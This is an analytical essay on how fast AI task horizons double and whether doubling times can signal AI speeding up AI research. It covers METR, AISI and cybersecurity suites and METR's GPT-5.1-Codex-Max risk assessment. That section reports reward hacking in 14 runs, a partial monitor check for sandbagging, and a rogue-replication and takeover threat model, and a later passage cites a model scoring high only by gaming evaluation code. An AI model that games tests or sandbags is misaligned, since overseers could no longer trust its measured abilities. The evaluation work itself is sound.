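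A one-off jump in task horizons can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose horizons double every seven months throughout, except that a new training method adds one extra doubling. Over any 14 months that include the jump, the horizon doubles three times, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months and an acceleration ratio of 1.5. Over the following 14 months, the doubling time is seven months again, though horizons remain twice as long as they would have been without the jump.

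Redwood also had a reason to expect diminishing returns. GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, so OpenAI seemed to be getting more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, and the gains from reinforcement learning on the same base model might run out. Redwood had taken seriously the arguments that reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over a quarter of that. Redwood expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years.

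Opus 4.6 was an early test of that forecast. With a 170-day doubling time, the time horizon would rise from Opus 4.5's five hours to 6.8 hours in two and a half months. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was almost twice as high, which counts against a slowdown, but the confidence interval includes 6.8 hours.

Faster growth from a new training method is real progress, and it can bring dangerous capabilities sooner. But human researchers devised the method, so the faster growth would not show that AI had begun to speed up research.

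### An uneven scale

Horizons could also have grown faster because models were crossing the easier range, between 2 and 30 minutes, that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had completed it, much as examiners judge a question by who gets it right, and related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

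Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's method f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a curve instead, which came out nearly flat across the easier range. The curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

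The flat stretch may be partly due to the time METR's testers spent reading instructions. If a five-minute task and a ten-minute task differ mainly in how long the instructions take to read, they will be about equally hard for an AI model.

The release dates only partly support this explanation. The best models were inside the flat stretch from 2023 until October 2024, when the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes. Horizons grew quickly in the second part of that period, doubling every 98 days from GPT-4o onwards. But the pause between November 2023 and May 2024 also falls inside the stretch, where progress should have been easiest. Growth also stayed fast after models left the stretch. The doubling time from o1, at 39 minutes, to GPT-5 was 136 days, whereas a return to normal difficulty should have brought it back towards seven months.

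Nguyen and Fithian's own results raise a stronger objection, because they imply that the faster growth in METR's chart is also present in their estimates of ability, α, which they had not converted into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and rescaling can stretch or shift a chart but cannot put a bend in it. The two probably match because METR's straight line cuts across the flat stretch, so a horizon of 10 minutes depends on how the model does on the whole suite and not just on 10-minute tasks.

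An uneven scale is therefore a poor explanation for the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, though it could matter more later. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising evenly on tasks longer than those in METR's suite.

### Growth that speeds up by itself

An exponential may simply be the wrong curve. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, included a forecast in which horizons grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, the total time for all the doublings is

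T + Tr + Tr² + … = T / (1 − r)

With T = 7 months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. The doubling time falls to 3.5 months after about 35 months, when horizons have grown roughly a hundredfold. A regulator would then calculate an acceleration ratio of 2, even if research had stayed at the same speed.

Kwa and colleagues point out that, by definition, an AI would have an infinite horizon if it could complete at least half of the tasks of any length that human experts can. Its success rate would then never fall below 50%, however long the tasks were. Reaching an infinite horizon would require growth faster than any exponential. Growth could also speed up because someone who can manage a project lasting several months probably has most of the skills needed for one lasting several years.

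Forecasters disagree about how soon this effect will matter. Redwood expected it to make a large difference eventually, but not before models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. It argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and that the skills needed for day- or week-long tasks are not enough for tasks lasting several months. Redwood gave a 10% to 15% chance that the effect would make doublings twice as fast as its 170-day forecast before that point, and reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%.

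Progress in 2025 was slower than the steep curve in *AI 2027* predicted. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, whereas GPT-5's was about 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly far below four hours. A gentler curve remains possible. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 analysis, Jonas Moss fitted four growth models to METR's results. The models fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

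One way to try to settle the matter is to study how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, called a constant hazard. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Under this model, every doubling of the horizon would represent the same gain in reliability, because it halves the risk per minute whether the horizon goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

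Later analyses found that success falls off more slowly than this on long tasks. They used a more general formula:

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. When κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and when κ is below 1, it seems to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that one analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people, and that Ord then dropped the assumption of constant risk. Halving the risk throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 2 when κ is 1, about 3.2 when κ is 0.6 and about 6.5 when κ is 0.37. If κ fell towards the human value in new models, steady gains in reliability would lengthen horizons at an ever faster rate.

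Zhao showed that the success curve can't support this reading. Suppose the risk of failure is constant throughout each task, but high for some tasks and low for others. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the low-risk ones, so the overall curve flattens as if the risk had fallen during the task. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 (about a fifth), METR's logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises as the task goes on.

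Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate differences between tasks from changes during a task, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving two open models the same opening steps in shorter and longer tasks. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared steps. The tasks were artificial and far simpler than METR's, but the result is a reason for caution about using success curves to predict whether horizon growth will speed up by itself.

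### AI that was already speeding up research

AI speeding up AI research is the explanation that matters most for a research-acceleration threshold, but it fits the dates worst. The researchers who developed the models of 2024 had help mostly from AI available in 2023 and early 2024, when the longest horizon METR had measured was under ten minutes. The maintainers of METR's code were 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders. If the same were true of AI developers, GPT-4o's nine-minute horizon would correspond to between half a minute and two minutes of their work.

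Help of that kind could save time, especially if researchers used it hundreds of times a day. It is less likely to have doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers would probably have had to become more than twice as productive. Developers may have had stronger models in-house than the public did, but a lead of several months would not change this conclusion much.

Forecasts of when AI would begin to speed up research also point to a later date. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Redwood expected research to speed up substantially at around the point where models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours was well short of both. These thresholds are judgements about the future rather than measurements. A more direct measure of the speed-up is labour uplift, which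 is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

AI may have contributed a little to the faster growth of 2025, when researchers had models with horizons of an hour or more, but it can hardly have been the main cause of the faster growth in 2024. New training methods are a better explanation, because their dates mostly match the periods of faster growth and the models improved in the ways one would expect from such training. For a threshold like Anthropic's, the ratio of 2.04 that METR's first study implied would therefore have been a false alarm, even if the 104-day doubling time was accurate.

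By early 2026, a large contribution from AI could no longer be ruled out on timing alone. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was close to the tens of hours at which Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation, and the upper end of its confidence interval was well beyond that level. A short doubling time could now be a sign that AI was speeding up research, but METR had too few long tasks in its suite to measure the doubling time as well as it had for the models of 2024.

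## How the doubling time changes with the set of tasks

Changing the set of tasks can change the doubling time even when the AI models stay the same. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1, and recalculated the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Suites built from other kinds of work give doubling times from three to 20 months.

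### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR needed longer tasks because most of those behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains. TH1 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 made their progress in that range. For TH1.1, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and changed the software that runs the tests, but kept its method of calculating horizons. The total number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, with HCAST tasks increasing from 97 to 157 and RE-Bench tasks falling from seven to five.

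Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1 to 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. That change is small compared with METR's TH1 confidence interval, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The doubling time changed more. A regulator who took the reference rate from TH1 and the current rate from TH1.1 would have calculated an acceleration ratio of 165/131, or 1.26, without any change in AI. Three revisions of that size in the same direction would produce a ratio of 2.

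The rise in Opus 4.5's horizon explains little of the shorter doubling time. GPT-4 came out 32 months before Opus 4.5, which is enough time for 5.9 doublings at the old rate and 7.4 at the new one. Opus 4.5's higher horizon accounts for only 0.15 of the 1.5 extra doublings. The rest must come from lower horizons for early models, higher horizons for other later models, or both.

Adding long tasks can change the slope of the trend line because they mostly affect the measured horizons of strong models. A model with a five-minute horizon will almost certainly fail an eight-hour task, and METR's curve already predicts that failure, so adding these tasks barely changes its horizon. For a model with a five-hour horizon, the same tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%.

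Removing flawed tasks can also change the doubling time. Suppose a weak model has a 15-minute horizon and a strong one a four-hour horizon, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, roughly the average on METR's suite. If a scoring fault makes a 30-minute task impossible, it lowers the strong model's score more, because the strong model would otherwise pass 86% of the time and the weak one 35%. If a two-hour task has a shortcut that any model can find, it raises the weak model's score more, because the weak model would otherwise pass 14% of the time and the strong one 65%. Both flaws bring the two horizons closer together, which lengthens the doubling time. Removing flawed tasks should therefore tend to shorten it, and 131 days is probably the better of the two estimates.

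The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time more than the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The new suite cut the doubling time by 21%, more than twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's robustness check. In its March 2026 analysis, METR likewise judged the mix of tasks to be the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of any choice about how to analyse the results.

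### A correction and 34 public tasks

METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure had the opposite effect and lengthened the doubling time. The procedure had mistakenly included regularization, a penalty on steep curves, which METR found had tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

An error of that kind makes the trend line too steep. If the correction lowered the newest model's horizon by 20%, the largest change METR reported, and left the oldest model's unchanged, a 131-day doubling time would become about 137 days. The error is small, but a regulator watching for a change in slope would have seen one caused entirely by a line of code.

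Leaving out the 34 of METR's 228 tasks that are public, including all five RE-Bench problems, had a much larger effect. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had always failed one of its problems, while Opus 4.6 always succeeded, and on three others the success rate rose from 50% or less to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR noted that Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation problems and suspected that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

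Measuring the models with or without the public tasks is reasonable, but the choice matters even more for the doubling time. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays at about five hours either way, the doubling time between the two models is two months with the public tasks and almost five months without them.

### Nine benchmarks from other fields

In July 2025, METR examined whether tasks unlike its own gave a similar trend. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new tests. Where a benchmark published results by difficulty, METR fitted its usual curve. Where there was only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as it does on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

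On science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. This was similar to METR's own tasks, where the doubling time was about four months. Horizons for operating a computer grew at a similar rate but were far shorter, about two years behind. The doubling time was about three months on mock papers for a high-school maths contest and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

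The ratio between those last two is almost seven, which is more than OpenAI's fivefold threshold for self-improvement. But the driving figure deserves less weight than the others. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and it relied on data from Tesla owners and tracking apps. It also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the 20-month figure reflects one product's progress more than that of self-driving as a whole.

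METR called any single benchmark's result fairly noisy, and some of the inputs were very rough. Kwa personally timed a sample of maths problems and estimated the length of the programming problems from memories of practising for job interviews. The method for estimating horizons from overall scores could also distort the trend. METR could check this on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, because it had detailed results there. The method made horizons appear to grow faster than they did in the detailed results. Success on that benchmark falls more steeply with task length than METR had assumed, so the method greatly overestimated horizons when overall scores were high.

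This is one example of a more general reason why suites disagree. On METR's logistic curve, doubling a model's horizon raises its log-odds of success on every task by β, the slope. If new models improve their log-odds on a suite by g per month, the doubling time is

T = β / g

If g is 0.15, horizons double every four months with METR's typical slope of 0.6 and every two months with a slope of 0.3, even though models improve at the tasks at the same rate in both cases. A short doubling time may therefore mean only that task length is weakly related to difficulty in that suite.

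Video questions are an extreme case because success depends so little on the video's length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that the model's success rate would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. If we treat the two groups as one-minute and 45-minute videos, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by only about 0.14 per doubling of length, a quarter of the usual slope. This is probably because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer than a question about a short one. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR counted only the length of the segments needed for the answer, and again found little or no relationship between length and success.

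Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, which surprised METR because the work resembles its own tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, human time predicted difficulty for weaker models, but not once the best models could answer most of the questions. METR excluded results with a slope below 0.25 from its main analysis. That rule is sensible, and a threshold would need it too, but it means that a suite that passes when a regulator adopts it can fail later.

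Restricting how models work on a task can also change the doubling time. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and found a doubling time of about a year, nearly three times METR's 131 days. Doubling times for its different task categories ranged from 246 to 387 days, a ratio of 1.57. The contrast with METR's figure suggests that much of the growth on ordinary task suites comes from models making better use of written reasoning, which would fit the new training methods of 2024.

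### Three estimates for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the one field outside general software where several groups have measured horizons separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time, eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. The later estimate covers 80% horizons since late 2024.

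Dividing the earlier estimate by the later one gives an acceleration ratio of 1.7 in three months. Very little of that can be a real change in the speed of AI research. AISI fits its line to few models, and it had even fewer for the earlier estimate, so each new release can change the slope considerably. The later estimate of 4.7 months, based on more models, was steadier, and leaving out any single model changed it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

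Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Its suite was poorly suited to answering this because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, there were few timed human attempts at those tasks, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the measured doubling time is probably longer than it would be with a much higher limit.

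Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive-security tasks with the help of ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget alone therefore added 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at the recent rate. If it had helped only the newest models, the doubling time since 2024 would have been about four months instead of 5.7.

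Peters (2025) earlier estimated a doubling time of about five months. Peters used five other benchmarks, gave each model one attempt per task and used AI-assisted estimates for many of the human times. All the longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which cover only a narrow part of real attacks. This weaker data gave nearly the same doubling time as Lyptus's better data, which is mildly reassuring about the rate. The horizons themselves, at six minutes for the best models of June 2025, were much further from other results.

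AISI compared its doubling time for cybersecurity tasks with METR's for software tasks. Over roughly the same period and at the same 80% success rate, AISI's data gave 4.7 months and METR's gave 4.2. The ratio of 1.12 is close for two suites with different tasks and different human testers. Some of the agreement is to be expected, because cybersecurity draws on programming skills and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

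### Which tasks would stand for AI research

A research-acceleration threshold requires a task suite that represents AI research or AI progress as a whole, and METR built its suites for neither purpose. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are open-ended research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 improved most on these five, so the measured time horizon would probably have grown faster in early 2026 if the suite had included more of them.

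WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems such as recognising a shape among scattered points, is closer to research, although its tasks are small. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that horizons on it doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. Nobody has timed people on these tasks, so four AI models estimated how long a typical researcher would need. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated times for three of the tasks, and these were three to eight times lower than the models' estimates, with the biggest gap at the highest scores. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months.

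WeirdML also shows that the horizon depends on the pass mark. Each task is treated as five tasks, with pass marks from 25% to 95%. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon at the high pass marks than at the low ones, even for work that should take a person equally long. This may be because a middling score can require a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily, while a very high score may depend on one good idea. If so, a research suite that rewarded competent work would give longer horizons than one that rewarded discoveries, and perhaps a different doubling time.

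An average over many skills may be the wrong thing to track. METR expects the date and speed of research automation to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated, and those are the skills that benchmarks are least likely to cover. In its January 2026 note, METR acknowledged that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. This is practical, but it favours skills that are about to improve, so the doubling time on such a suite will tend to be shorter than on a random sample of research work.

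The skills left out may also improve in jumps. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of computer use, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of the failed attempts it examined. A fix for clicking could greatly lengthen horizons on that benchmark within months. On a suite that represented all of AI research, a similar one-time improvement might be mistaken for a faster trend.

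### Fixing the suite in advance

Whoever sets a threshold could avoid some of these problems by specifying in advance the task suite, the token budget, and the models used to set the reference rate. A single doubling time would not work for every suite, and the table shows how much the twofold mark would differ between them.

| Tasks | Measured by | Doubling time | Twofold mark |
|---|---|---|---|
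| Mock maths contest | METR | about 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Software and research (TH1.1) | METR | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Cybersecurity, 80% horizon | AISI | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Small machine-learning problems | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Answers without written reasoning | *Think Fast* | about 12 months | 6 months |
| Driving (Tesla) | METR | about 20 months | 10 months |

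Naming TH1.1 as the task suite would have prevented the false ratio of 1.26, but only temporarily. METR already called the suite nearly saturated in the progress report that covered its release, and had switched to TH2 by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported on research-related abilities.

A fixed suite would also become less informative over time. Even if no developer saw the tasks, horizons on the suite would increasingly depend on how much models had been trained on similar work that a program can score, and METR notes that such training is already extensive. This would make progress look faster than it is, so it would cause false alarms for a threshold more often than missed ones.

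Statistics offices deal with a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and join the two series. METR could do the same by testing the reference models on each new suite, so that the old and new doubling times always come from the same tasks.

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 suggests that using one suite throughout would help less than one might expect. METR's long-run trend stayed similar, but the trend since 2023 became faster. If we take the long-run doubling time as 212 days on both suites, the acceleration ratio for recent models is 1.28 on TH1 and 1.62 on TH1.1. These ratios differ by 26%, even though each uses a single suite. Fithian's finding that the scale of METR's tasks is uneven is another reason to expect such a difference, because the old and new models are at different points on that scale.

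Measuring the doubling time on several suites would make a misleading result less likely. If it halved at the same time on METR's tasks, AISI's and a set of machine-learning problems, a quirk in one suite couldn't explain the change. More computing power or a new training method still could, since either would speed up progress on all of them. The suites would need separate tasks and separately measured human times, both of which METR describes as very expensive to produce. Measurements would now be most useful on week-long research problems, but nobody has yet timed people on a suite of them.

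The disagreements between suites cast much less doubt on the original finding that horizons grow exponentially. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, even where horizons were only a minute or two. Its benchmarks may come disproportionately from fields where researchers expected progress, but the pattern also holds for driving, which METR measured on real roads. Forecasters can tolerate moderate differences in the rate. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 14 months at METR's 4.2-month doubling time and 19 months at Lyptus's 5.7, so a forecaster who used the wrong one would be off by five months. But Lyptus's doubling time is 1.36 times METR's, and an error of that size would be too large for a regulator looking for a twofold acceleration.

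## A doubling time used to rule out a threshold: METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Showing that AI is well below a threshold takes less precision than telling when AI has crossed it. In November 2025, METR used the growth of task horizons to argue that OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold within the next six months, even if horizons grew about as fast as past data allowed. The argument was part of a risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR tested before OpenAI released it.

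METR's baseline is researchers without AI, so any speed-up from existing tools counts towards the ten. METR also looked for "rogue replication", an AI's ability to get and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people. METR thought the risk of an AI takeover was probably low as long as models could do neither. Both dangers could come from a model that OpenAI was using internally but had not yet released, so METR needed to put an upper bound on the capabilities of models OpenAI might develop, as well as test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

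In its earlier assessment of GPT-5, METR ruled out danger from "incremental development", meaning further improvements no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later considered this circular, because it defines the safe period by how little the models improve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it instead fixed the period at six months, so it needed a growth rate to estimate how much models would improve in that time.

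### From under three hours to a bound of 20

On the 170 tasks of TH1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes). METR projected this forward with the same kind of bootstrap as in its first study. Each random redraw of the tasks and attempts gave both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years. Taking both from the same redraw makes the bound more cautious, because a redraw with many long tasks that only the newest model can do raises that model's horizon and also steepens the trend. Extreme projections are therefore more common than if METR drew the two separately.

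METR then moved the starting point back by 60 days because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release. The extra 60 days of growth raise every projected horizon by 22% if the doubling time is seven months and by 41% if it is four.

Finally, for each future date METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in 40 exceeded. The value for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of extending the trend would give values below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its bound.

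Different combinations of errors could produce a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. Reaching it from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes takes 2.3 doublings in about seven months (five months to mid-April, plus the 60 days), a doubling time of three months. Reaching it from the upper end of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, takes only 1.2 doublings, a doubling time of almost six months. The figure therefore allows for unusually fast growth or a badly underestimated horizon, but not both.

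The one-in-40 chance also applies only if the trend holds. METR had been making forward projections for just eight months. It warned that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend, and it had no estimate of how likely such a break was.

### Whether the starting point was too low

If METR had underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, its projections for later dates would also be too low, so it looked for reasons why 2 hours 42 minutes might be an underestimate. Some of the model's failures came from faulty tasks. When METR removed seven of these tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the newer model's proportional lead did not change.

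The model also cheated on some tasks. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 as reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work as intended. METR counted these 14 runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have given a horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes.

With both changes together, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR described as still far from concerning. But its confidence interval ran up to 17.4 hours, already above the bound for April. Adding the 60-day allowance at a seven-month doubling time would have put the upper end at about 21 hours on the day of release. METR had good reasons not to use this horizon as its starting point, since cheating doesn't demonstrate ability at the task, and looking for faulty tasks only among a model's failures can raise its score but not lower it. Even so, METR's 20-hour bound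 depended on how it scored a few dozen runs.

Other checks supported the lower figure. The model did worse with OpenAI's own Codex software than with METR's scaffold, and extra tokens made little difference beyond five million per attempt. METR also looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found none. This is fairly weak evidence, because METR used a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples and applied it to only part of the sample.

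The most direct evidence came from two projects that METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. Two tasks are a very small sample, but they tested the model at the length where METR had set its bound, which the rest of the suite barely did.

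METR also estimated the longest horizon TH1 could measure. It scored an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task, and got about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR offered this as a rough minimum for what the suite could measure, though a generous one, because the imaginary agent benefited from every lucky run. METR could calculate a 20-hour bound from TH1, but probably couldn't have used TH1 to tell whether a later model had reached 20 hours.

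### From 20 hours to less than a tenfold speed-up

METR had no measured way to convert a horizon into a research speed-up, so it relied on judgement for the last step of the argument. An agent with a 50% horizon below 20 hours would fail more than half the time at projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game just from playing it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the agent would also fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

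According to METR, a tenfold speed-up would probably require close to full automation of engineering with very little oversight. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. A simple formula makes the point clearer. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work, and checking that work takes people a fraction *r* of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The speed-up is then

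S = 1 / ((1 − a) + ar)

If AI does all the work and *r* is 0.1, S is exactly 10. If *r* is 0.2, S cannot exceed 5, however good the AI is. If *r* is 0.05, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do about 95% of the work. If it does 80%, the speed-up is about 4. The formula leaves out the time AI takes to do its share and the time people spend redoing work it failed at, so real speed-ups would be smaller.

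This argument depends more on the checking time than on the 20-hour horizon. With the typical slope of METR's success curves, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would succeed at about 93% of one-hour tasks. If researchers split their work into one-hour pieces and knew without checking which ones had failed, they would have to redo only 7% of it, for a speed-up of about 14. But they have to check the work to find the failures, and the time this takes keeps the speed-up below ten. METR's conclusion would be weaker at a company whose engineers stopped reading AI-written code closely or left the checking to other models.

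But much of researchers' work isn't coding. If coding takes half their time, instant, flawless code would only double their speed. METR didn't need this point to reach its conclusion, but it strengthens that conclusion.

METR also relied on its experience that agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. Models that could solve many hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's trial with experienced developers had found little or no benefit from early-2025 AI. METR therefore treated the horizon as an upper limit on practical ability. That was sensible for a six-month forecast, although the experience came from models with horizons of a few hours at most.

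METR judged that a 20-hour horizon was too short to make a tenfold speed-up likely, but it did not name a horizon that would be long enough. It could therefore use the argument to rule the threshold out, but not to show when OpenAI crossed it. The margin may also have been small, because Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research at tens of hours, a range that begins roughly at METR's bound. Even at a seven-month doubling time, another six months of growth would have raised the April figure from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 24 hours, so the same method could not have given the same reassurance for a full year.

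### What METR took on trust

METR measured the horizon and calculated the growth rate from results, most of which it had published. It relied on OpenAI for much of the other information it used. It sent the company a checklist of questions on 5 November and received the most critical answers five days later. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them.

OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. If OpenAI had withheld a much better scaffold, for example, METR's measured horizon would have been too short.

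The 60-day allowance also depended on trust. METR chose the figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and reports that confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour bound. Outsiders can't check this. If OpenAI's internal models had been six months ahead instead of two, the extra four months of growth at a four-month doubling time would have doubled every projected horizon, raising the 13-hour-25-minute projection to almost 27 hours.

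METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator who wanted to use the same argument would need the right to find out how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones, because public horizon measurements can't show that.

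### The projection at other doubling times

METR based its bound on growth rates from several years of OpenAI models. The table instead uses three fixed doubling times, starting from either METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or the upper end of its confidence interval. All the figures include the 60-day allowance, so they describe models OpenAI might have had in-house. Public models would take two months longer to reach 20 hours.

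| Doubling time | Mid-April 2026 horizon, from 2h 42m | Mid-April 2026 horizon, from 5h 50m | Time from release to 20 hours, from 2h 42m | Time from release to 20 hours, from 5h 50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4 hours | 11.7 hours | 18 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 9.1 hours | 19.6 hours | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 13.6 hours | 29.4 hours | 7 months | 3 months |

Starting from the central estimate, the horizon stays below 20 hours throughout the six months at all three doubling times. If it starts at the upper end and doubles every four months, it reaches 20 hours after about five months, within the period METR had declared safe. METR's January 2026 suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for recent models, close to the table's middle row. The 20-hour bound was therefore reasonable but did not leave an especially large margin.

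METR's argument rules out faster AI research by assuming that AI will keep improving at its old pace, but the old doubling time would no longer apply if research sped up. The assumption is less circular than it looks, because models would have to become much more capable before they could speed up researchers tenfold, and until then the old trend should be a fair guide. Smaller speed-ups could still come earlier and lead to further speed-ups. If progress had run at twice the seven-month pace throughout, the horizon would have reached only 10.8 hours by mid-April, or about 30 hours at twice the four-month pace. METR's argument could therefore be right about the tenfold threshold even if AI progress had already doubled in speed, which would have met a threshold like Anthropic's.

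### How the forecast turned out

METR had added three more OpenAI models to its public results by April 2026. It first estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes, according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. After METR corrected its fitting procedure in March, the estimate fell to about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Aigazine reported about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, also before the correction. A similar reduction would put that model just under 6 hours. The GPT-5.4 figures are less certain because they come from preliminary results described in Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article written largely by AI. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June.

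| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon, cheating scored as failure | 50% horizon, cheating scored as success |
|---|---|---|---|
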